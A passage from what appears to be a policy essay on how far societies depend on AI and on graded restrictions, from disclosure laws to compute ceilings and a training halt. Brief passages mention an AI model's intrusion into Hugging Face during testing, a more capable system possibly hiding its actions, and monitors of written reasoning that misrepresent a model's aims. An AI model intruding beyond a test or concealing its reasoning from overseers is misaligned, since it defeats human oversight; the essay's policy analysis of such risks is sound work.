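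Growth depends on how much investment *changes*, so a figure like this does not mean that the economy would stop without AI. Suppose companies spend $400 billion on data centres one year and $700 billion the next. The extra $300 billion adds 1% to a $30 trillion economy, less whatever is spent on imported chips. If spending then stays at $700 billion, it adds nothing to growth the following year, although companies are building as fast as before. If it falls back to $400 billion, it takes 1% off. In each case, existing data centres and the services on them keep running.

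The economy also depends on AI through share prices, because people spend less when falling shares make them feel poorer. Michael Cembalest of the bank JPMorgan estimated, also in September 2025, that AI-related companies had produced 75% of the returns on the S&P 500 index of large American firms since ChatGPT appeared. A month later, Gita Gopinath, formerly the deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, calculated that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would wipe out about $20 trillion of American household wealth and reduce growth by about 2 percentage points.

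These estimates are more than a year old, but they are large enough that a government planning a halt to training would have to prepare for a recession. It could respond with familiar tools, such as higher government spending and lower interest rates, and in time builders and engineers would find other work. But those tools can't replace a service that has been shut off, such as a hospital's triage system. Losing a working service is therefore more dangerous than an equally expensive fall in investment, unless that fall bankrupts the companies that run the services.

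Investment might also fall without any restriction. If investors decide that AI will not earn back what it cost, shares will drop whatever the government does, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole loss to a later restriction. If a restriction triggers the fall, it is responsible, though perhaps only for the timing.

### Removing Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They warned that once these models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

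The foreword to the report, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is more careful, applying the years and billions to earlier Chinese technology. Congress was warned about Huawei's and ZTE's network equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The foreword's only claim about AI models is that replacing them "can take months of work".

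The case of DoorDash, a food delivery company, supports the lower figure. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each. DoorDash told congressional committees that one of them, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The company had some reason to make switching sound easy, since Congress was asking whether it had become dependent on China. The split is still believable, because engineers can switch a simple summarising tool to a different model in an afternoon, but have to test everything again if they have spent a year tuning other software around one model's behaviour.

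Finding the models may take longer than replacing them. They are harder to spot than a radio on a tower, because developers can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised it. Spending records don't help much either. Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, and has paid Alibaba nothing for them. The committees want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product. Such a list would help any government that might need to withdraw a dangerous model, wherever the model came from.

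Open weights also protect users from suddenly losing access to a model, which can happen to a firm that rents Claude or ChatGPT. Airbnb runs its copies on servers in the United States, so neither an outage in China nor a decision by the Chinese government can shut them off, although Airbnb could lose access to newer versions.

The chairs were arguing for a national effort to build American open-weight models, and growing dependence helps their case. Their examples are also companies that book holidays, deliver meals and sell programming tools. If all three had to stop using Chinese models tomorrow, customers would be worse off for a few months, but it is hard to see an essential function failing, which is the test of economic necessity. The report is better evidence that models get harder to remove over time, which would also make later restraint harder politically.

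### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

The most careful studies of what happens when a government cuts off access to AI examine Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which then ran on a model that is now obsolete. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days from 27 to 30 March with the four from 3 to 6 April, stopping before Easter. Their method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the ban as:

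(Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The second bracket removes anything that affected all four countries, such as people leaving early for the holiday.

Across all users, the ban had no significant effect on the amount or quality of code. About 23% of users produced something on an average day, with or without ChatGPT. But developers became less likely to close "issues", the bug reports and requests that users file against a project. The chance that a developer closed one on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%. Less experienced developers did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 8% more likely to produce something, though this result is only weakly significant, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been wasting time on answers they could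 not recognise as wrong. The effect was largest two days after the ban and then shrank.

People still sometimes cite the first version of this paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), for the claim that the ban halved developers' output for two days. That version, which the 2024 paper replaces, covered about 8,000 users. The halving applied only to software releases, which are rare, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of those users' activity showed no significant change.

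Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same Italian ban on ChatGPT, comparing developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal. They followed 88,022 developers for the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, by 6.4%. Developers' use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%. When access returned, they did 9.6% more reviewing and discussion to help one another.

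The longer study deserves more weight because programmers plan, write, test and revise over weeks, so four days may be too short for a loss to appear. Its 6.4% drop in output is also an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of them had been using it and the rest were unaffected, the users' output fell by about 19%. Still, the two studies covered different countries and used different measures, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

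Neither study measures a complete loss of AI. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard still worked in Italy. Searches for virtual private networks, which let people get around the block, also jumped within days. Bonabi and colleagues tested for this kind of evasion and concluded that it had not changed their results much.

The larger change since April 2023 is in how people work. Programmers then asked ChatGPT questions and copied whatever looked useful from the answers. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong. In 2026 agents write, test and submit complete code changes, and a programmer may supervise several at once. A ban would now stop the work agents do as well as remove a source of advice. The finding that beginners do better without AI very probably no longer holds, and 6.4% is best read as the smallest loss a similar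 ban would now cause in software.

### Dropped suppliers and school bans

Customers who lose one AI supplier in 2026 usually move to another. Legion, which sued when Fable 5 went offline in June, could still buy other companies' models. Some firms change suppliers to save money. Fortune (2026) reported in July that DoorDash's technology chief considered a Moonshot model better and cheaper. A firm that moves one tool to a Chinese model for its price could presumably move it back if the law required it.

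In February 2026, in a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase them out. That matches DoorDash's estimate for its hardest case, but politicians set the deadline, so it is weak evidence of how long the work takes. The extra time for some agencies suggests that officials thought an immediate switch would do harm there but not elsewhere.

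Schools differ in that they are giving up a use of AI rather than a supplier. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. Education Week reported that New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. It is too early to know how these restrictions have affected learning. A Stanford review, which Education Week described in November, found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

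Teachers taught without chatbots until late 2022 and most still can, so the bans carry little risk of stopping an essential service. If the districts compare results between the grades that lost AI and those that kept it, they will learn more about the use of AI in schools than they could from any adoption survey. That comparison will be harder in Los Angeles because its moratorium covers everyone.

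### A long or general withdrawal

In all these cases people had an alternative. Italians had Copilot, and on 3 September everyone had Gemini and could expect a fix by midday. The evidence therefore shows that people in 2026 mostly switch easily from one AI system to another, but it shows much less about how they would manage without any.

Estimating the loss from a long interruption based on short ones is risky. Over time, people find other ways to work, which reduces the loss, but unfixed bugs and unanswered customer requests also accumulate, which increases it. The Italian studies offer tentative evidence that the backlog had the larger effect in software, at least for the first month. Nobody knows whether the same is true of an insurer or a hospital, or what would happen in the second year.

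The economy's dependence on AI is also changing quickly. The Census Bureau's figure for all businesses rose by more than 40% in under eleven months. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it rose from about 30% in February to about 40% in October. Estimates of AI's effects are already out of date. The executives who reported no change in productivity answered by March 2026 and were describing the previous three years, when few of their firms could have been using agents that work alone for hours.

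Those executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by only 0.7% over the next three years. If they are right, most of the people who could do the work without AI will still work at those firms in 2029. But even with such a small average decline, one company could have let go of nearly all its junior programmers, or a clinic could have nobody left to code its insurance claims. The Census Bureau could find out by asking businesses, in a survey it already runs, how long they could operate without AI.

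## Levels of restriction, from conditions on use to a halt in training

Existing laws and published proposals contain roughly six levels of restriction on AI. The lowest requires developers to publish safety plans but doesn't stop any AI from being built or used. The highest would halt the training of almost all new general-purpose models, possibly for decades.

| Level | What it stops | Who enforces it | Main cost | How easily undone |
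|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audit | Nothing, if the developer reports as required | State governments, with fines | Paperwork and auditors' fees | Easily, by repeal |
| Rules by use | A short list of uses | EU and national regulators | Compliance work, a few lost uses | Conditions fairly easily, bans only by a new law |
| Limits on access | Use of a capability by people who have not qualified for it | The developer, sometimes on government orders | Legitimate users turned away | Within days, if the developer hosts the model |
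| Pacing | For a time, the use of new models to build better ones; training runs without matching safeguards | A regulator, with evaluators inside the company | Slower progress, a smaller lead over rivals | Within days, though the lead may not return |
| Compute ceilings | Any model above a fixed size or speed | Governments and chip makers | Whatever larger models would have done | By raising the number |
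| Halt in large-scale training | Nearly all new general-purpose models, and research towards them | A coalition of states with inspectors | Years of progress, a fall in AI investment | Slowly, once research teams have broken up |

The levels are ranked by how much AI activity each one stops overall. A narrow rule can still severely harm one company. For example, a firm that sells only emotion-reading software for classrooms has lost its whole European market.

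### Disclosure and audit laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as following the same template. The New York law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing severe risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but only 24 if the danger is imminent, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains.

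The fines are small for companies of this size, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives New York's maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for OpenAI or Anthropic the share is far smaller.

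Illinois goes furthest because it requires an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor may see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer substantially complied. The audit can catch a company that ignores its own safety plan, but is less useful against one that writes an undemanding plan and follows it. None of the three laws sets a level of danger at which a developer has to stop.

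These laws impose little burden and give regulators information they would need before doing anything harsher. Without incident reports, for example, a government would struggle to judge whether to halt a training run.

### The EU's tiers

The EU AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned a short list of practices. They include scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database, predicting purely from someone's personality that they will commit a crime, and reading the emotions of employees or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. Regulators can fine a company that breaks a ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Few of these uses are economically necessary, so society loses little from the bans.

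High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, remain legal under conditions. The developer has to manage risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

Since August 2025 the Act has also regulated general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is a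 heavy restriction.

The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list or remove them unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, but changing the list of bans requires a new law.

### Limits on who may use a capability

A regulator may want to stop some people from using a capability without banning the model that has it. Nearly every such limit prevents some legitimate use as well as some misuse. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They think such a limit is warranted when other measures are not enough, misuse could do great harm, and the capability can be limited in a targeted way.

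Suppose a million people use a model that can find flaws in software, and 100 of them are criminals. A filter that stops 95% of the criminals and wrongly refuses 2% of everyone else would stop 95 criminals and turn away about 20,000 legitimate users, or about 210 for each criminal stopped. If a refusal costs a legitimate user $10 on average, the filter is worth having only if the criminals it stops would each have done more than about $2,100 of damage on average. Someone sending clumsy scam emails might not do that much, but someone attacking a hospital would do far more, so even a crude filter can be justified when the potential harm is bad enough. But if the criminals can move to another model, the filter prevents no damage and still turns away 20,000 legitimate users.

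Developers can limit either what people do with the model or who uses it. Filters limit what people do. Early filters were clumsy, and in 2023 OpenAI's image generator blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden in a funny hat announcing his campaign. Limits on users rely on measures such as identity checks and lists of known scammers. They work best when legitimate users are few and easy to recognise, such as laboratories that need to predict whether a new compound is toxic. They work badly against phishing, because millions of people write honest emails every day that look much like fraudulent ones.

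Sometimes it is better to intervene outside AI. Someone who has used AI to design a toxin still has to make it. Anderljung and Hazell point out that export controls on chemical weapons focus more on ingredients than on information.

Limits on access usually work only if the developer hosts the model. Users could disable the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, by removing a few lines of code. A developer that hosts its model can tighten or loosen access within days, but it may still be unable to apply a particular limit. In June, Anthropic had to block foreigners but could not tell which users were foreigners.

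Anthropic has since imposed a broader limit on itself. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Outsiders could more easily check whether this condition for ending the pause had been met if Anthropic named the score the classifiers must reach.

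### Amodei's five principles

Limits on access don't control how fast developers build more capable models. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three ways to control that speed. Input limits restrict developers' resources, such as computing power. Safety gates block further development until a model meets a standard. Speed limits cap the amount of progress in a given period. Leicht would combine all three.

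On 30 November Amodei turned his September plan into an outline for legislation that uses the last two. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases it on five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, test and audit the models. The government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
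3. Evaluators with roughly the access of an employee work inside each company and check that its safety practices are adequate.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. A qualified agency blocks the training or deployment of models that reach set levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

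Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, points out that the power to block training and the capability thresholds together nearly amount to a licence to train. This would be a much bigger change than anything in the state laws. Amodei wants this regime to be a minimum that states could exceed, and he would leave companies liable for harm even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

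When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to bank examiners. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November outline would address this objection by letting the government block a model. But no legislature has passed it, and the evaluators already at Anthropic aren't backed by any such power.

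Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that companies spend on improving their models. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) prefers the cap. They disagree partly about whether anyone can yet judge if a model's safeguards match its abilities. Amodei asks for a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports the government's power to block models, but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

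A cap avoids some of those judgements because inspectors only have to count computing power. But it slows a careful developer as much as a careless one, and Leicht thinks input limits are easy to game. A company could, for instance, record its experiments as product work. Until safety tests improve, nobody can measure whether a threshold has been reached, so a cap may still be more reliable even if companies sometimes evade it.

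On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only as safeguards were shown to work. As Parekh notes, the proposal included no role for government and no means of enforcement.

### The speed limit on self-improvement

Developers have used AI for years to write data-filtering code and speed up the arithmetic on their chips, so a ban on all self-improvement would outlaw ordinary engineering. Amodei's proposed speed limit sets a waiting period, which avoids having to list forbidden tasks. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model, nobody could use it to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could extend the wait substantially.

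Research would continue during the wait with the previous model, so the company would lose less time than the rule suggests. If *s*₀ is the speed of research with the old model, *s*₁ the speed with the new one and *W* the length of the wait, then:

delay per model = *W* × (1 − *s*₀/*s*₁)

If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 60-day wait costs 10 days. If it would double the speed, the same wait costs 30 days. The rule therefore has most effect when each model speeds up research a great deal, which is when Amodei most wants to slow things down. (The formula assumes that building the next model takes longer than the wait.)

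These delays add up over successive models. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. On these estimates, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year, while Amodei hoped in September that pacing would provide an extra year or two. The estimates all come from one model of how AI progress speeds up, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

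Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. According to Parekh, the new model can be used immediately for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. A law binding every American company would remove some of that pressure.

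The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Both may be right, since Anthropic could lose a good deal of business in six weeks without the industry slowing much. The better argument for the delay is the work Anthropic did during it, including moving staff to security and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

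Enforcing a waiting period requires knowing when it started. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, suggests that the developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version of a model. The developer could use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to repair the damage from a harmful model.

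A developer might try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Under annawang's proposal, the wait applies once a model is substantially more capable than the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements would eventually add up to trigger it. The developer would judge this itself and face a penalty if it wrongly claimed that the rule did not apply. Training could continue during the wait, because a ban on it would let better algorithms accumulate unused.

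A waiting period is easy to undo and barely affects customers, who could use the new model while the company's own researchers waited. The main worry is that China would gain ground. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because Chinese companies also do their own research.

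### Compute ceilings and Aguirre's tiers

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would set fixed limits instead of slowing the pace. Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay he published in 2025, proposes two ceilings. No AI output could depend on more than 10²⁷ computing operations in total, and no system could run at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That speed would take about 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, running at full capacity on one system. Aguirre aims to prevent a runaway to superintelligence while leaving most AI unaffected.

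The essay's *Appendixes* (Keep the Future Human) explain what counts toward the ceiling on computing. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the computing that went into the large one counts too, so that developers can't get around the ceiling by copying a larger model.

Much of the enforcement would happen inside the chips. Modern phones already block the installation of software that the phone maker has not approved, and AI chips could have similar locks. A chip could report its location, connect only to chips on an approved list, and stop working when its permission to compute ran out. Because very few companies make advanced chips, Aguirre thinks governments could check compliance without looking at anyone's data or models.

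In the worked example, the United States first tells companies to stop new training runs above the ceiling. Within about a year, it requires them to register runs above 10²⁵ operations and to get remote permission to operate clusters equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. It then negotiates an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency could lower the ceiling if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety.

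The rules for systems below the ceiling would depend on three properties. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks with little human oversight, in generality if it can do many things nobody specifically trained it for, and in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, and GPT-4 is strong only in generality.

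| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, with a kill switch that cannot be removed |
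| Above either ceiling | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would also have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could escape the strictest liability by making the system narrower, weaker or less independent. This is the best feature of the proposal, because it gives companies a reason to build less dangerous systems, whereas a waiting period only delays the more dangerous ones.

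Aguirre accepts that computing power is a rough measure of danger. He adds the tiers and the liability because he thinks the compute ceilings, unless quite low, would probably not prevent systems capable of serious disruption. Compute thresholds also become less effective as chips and algorithms improve.

### The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, put the limit a thousand times lower. Under the treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free. The proposed ban would cover models far smaller than those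 that existing laws treat as frontier models:

| Training compute (operations) | Which rule starts there |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring under the Scher agreement |
| 10²⁴ | Ban under the Scher agreement |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's systemic-risk duties; reporting under Aguirre's plan |
| 10²⁶ | New York's definition of a frontier model |
| 10²⁷ | Ban under Aguirre's plan |

The paper estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the paper's limit, a developer could not train an equivalent model today. The limit is deliberately cautious because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

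Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the threshold for approval and about five years to reach the threshold for the ban. One hidden cluster of this size would therefore be little threat by itself. But 30 such clusters could reach the ban threshold in two months if their owners could link them efficiently, so inspectors would also have to check whether owners were combining clusters.

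The United States and China would lead the coalition. Their intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. At first they would need continuing physical access, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and export controls, and the coalition would disrupt attempts to build superintelligence if necessary.

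A limit on computing would not be enough, because better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same chips. The agreement therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make cheating easier to hide. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this restriction. It is the most intrusive part of the proposal, because research is harder to detect than a chip cluster, which draws a lot of power. In the United States, it would also face the objections to prior restraint.

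Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think racing to superintelligence is worse. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Because existing models would keep running, the economic damage would come mainly through investment and share prices. The moratorium that civil society groups demanded in September also covers deployment and sale, so it could shut down a service people need, whereas the Scher agreement mostly prevents better ones.

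### An internet agent at each level

Suppose a large American company trains an agent using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The agent can browse the web, write and run programs, send emails and spend money, and it works for hours without checking with anyone. It matches human experts at many tasks.

Under the state laws, the company must publish its safety plan and report serious incidents, but it can launch the agent on schedule without changing it. From 2028, an auditor will check whether the company followed the plan.

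In Europe the company also has to test the agent for systemic risks and reduce them. An employer cannot use it to read the emotions of staff in video meetings. From December 2027, an employer that uses it to screen job applicants has to follow the high-risk rules. People can still use the agent to book holidays or write software.

Under limits on access, ordinary customers might get a version that asks before spending money and refuses to probe other people's networks. Security firms that had proved their identity could use the full version. The company would keep records connecting each action to an account, so the police could trace an attack.

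Under Amodei's principles, outside testers would examine the agent before its release, and evaluators inside the company would watch how staff used it. If it was good at hacking and the company could not contain it, an agency could stop the release or even the training. Otherwise customers could use the agent immediately, but for 60 to 90 days the company's researchers could not use it to help build a more capable successor. The rule would have to cover rival laboratories too, or they could rent the agent to improve their own models.

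Aguirre's ceiling would allow the agent, but his tiers would put it in the strictest permitted category because it is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The company would need approval before training and a safety case before release. If it redesigned the agent to ask a person before every important step, the agent might count as strong in only two properties and face lighter rules. A successor with ten times as much training would be illegal.

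The Scher agreement would forbid the company to train the agent, because the training would be 300 times over the limit. If the agent already existed, people could probably keep using it in monitored data centres. However, the agreement protects only "current, safe" applications, so the coalition would have to decide whether an agent that can hack counts as safe.

The Hugging Face intrusion involved no customer, so limits on access would not have prevented it. A waiting period would not have prevented it either, because the intrusion began during a test, and testing can continue during the wait. A risk assessment before internal use might have prevented the intrusion if it had led OpenAI to contain the test properly.

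### Starting high or starting low

The best argument for starting with a severe restriction is that the first clear warning could be the disaster itself. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Aguirre thinks it is dangerous to build a system first and decide afterwards whether it is safe, because a company that has spent a fortune on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it.

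Delay may also make severe restrictions harder to enforce, because chips spread and smaller clusters become more powerful. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this proposal, if China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

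The case for starting with mild rules is that they may be enough, in which case severe ones would sacrifice a great deal needlessly. Anderljung and Hazell would limit a capability only if milder rules were insufficient. Amodei believes good engineering and regulation can make the risks very small, and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". An American halt would also achieve little by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to stop and then resume from a worse position.

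Leicht also argues for moderate restrictions on grounds that opponents of regulation might accept. If AI frightens politicians and nobody has prepared a sensible way to slow it down, they will choose a crude one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two, which the industry may dislike even more than pacing.

The Hugging Face incident gives some support to starting with light restrictions, since a warning came while the damage was small. But it is one case, and a more capable system might have hidden what it was doing.

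Starting at a low level of restriction is safe only if the government can move to a higher one quickly, and some levels take much longer to prepare than others. A regulator could order a 60-day wait within weeks if the law already allowed it. Aguirre's plan gives the United States about a year to register training runs and put large clusters under remote permission, and setting up an international inspectorate would take longer. If Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm of agents could appear within 6 to 12 months, a government that waited for a clear warning before starting to count chips would be too late.

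A government can reduce this problem by imposing few restrictions at first while preparing for stricter ones. Registering chips and large training runs doesn't stop anyone from training, and it costs far less than a halt. It would make it possible to impose a ceiling later, and easier to show that no ceiling was needed.

The right starting level also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. The option-value argument therefore favours starting with a strict rule on publishing weights, and with milder rules, testing and limits on access, for models a company hosts itself. Training falls in between, because a company can delete a model it has trained, provided nobody has stolen it and it has not already got out.

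## When to begin and when to tighten

A government that begins with light restrictions has to decide in advance what would make it impose heavier ones. If it waits until something alarming happens, companies will dispute how alarming it was, and officials will be tempted to ask for more evidence. The trigger can be a measured capability, an incident, a fast rate of progress, a failed safeguard or an estimated probability of harm.

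### What each kind of trigger catches and misses

Tests of a model's abilities can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt, but only if somebody thought to test for it, and they show little about the next model. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, for novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, for weapons that are not novel. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. When each model is slightly better than the last, a company can see the threshold coming and prepare. But if a single model jumps from well below the threshold to well above it, the company finds out only after the model exists and could be stolen.

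Incidents reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work for long periods. When staff tried it out, it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access. But waiting for incidents means that something has to go wrong first, and a company that fears a restriction has a reason not to look very hard for incidents.

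A trigger based on the rate of progress can work even when nobody knows which ability will be dangerous. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a shared limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company decided to publish how its own scores have changed, but its proposal leaves the threshold open. An unusually large improvement would be a good reason for closer examination. But better tools can make a model much better at hacking without changing its perplexity. Slow progress can also reach a dangerous level.

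A failed safeguard is often the easiest trigger to recognise. If a company may train a model only because the model cannot reach the internet, and the model then reaches it, the permission should lapse whether or not any harm followed. This trigger works only for dangers that some safeguard was meant to stop, and only if the company would notice the failure. OpenAI's monitors, for example, read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning is not always an accurate account of what the model is trying to do.

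Regulators in other industries often set a limit on the probability of harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can estimate that rate from long records of part failures, but AI has no equivalent records.

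The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting the risk that each frontier AI company may create, with outside assessors estimating that risk. In its example, each company could create at most a 1% risk of an existential catastrophe per month. If three companies all stayed exactly at that limit for a year, the total risk would be about 30%.

### Turning a risk threshold into a capability threshold

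Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. This involves deciding how much risk is acceptable, then mapping how a model could lead to harm, and then identifying the abilities that would push the risk over the limit.

Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables someone to acquire a biological weapon. A simple risk model is:

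added risk = serious attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × rise in each attempt's chance of success

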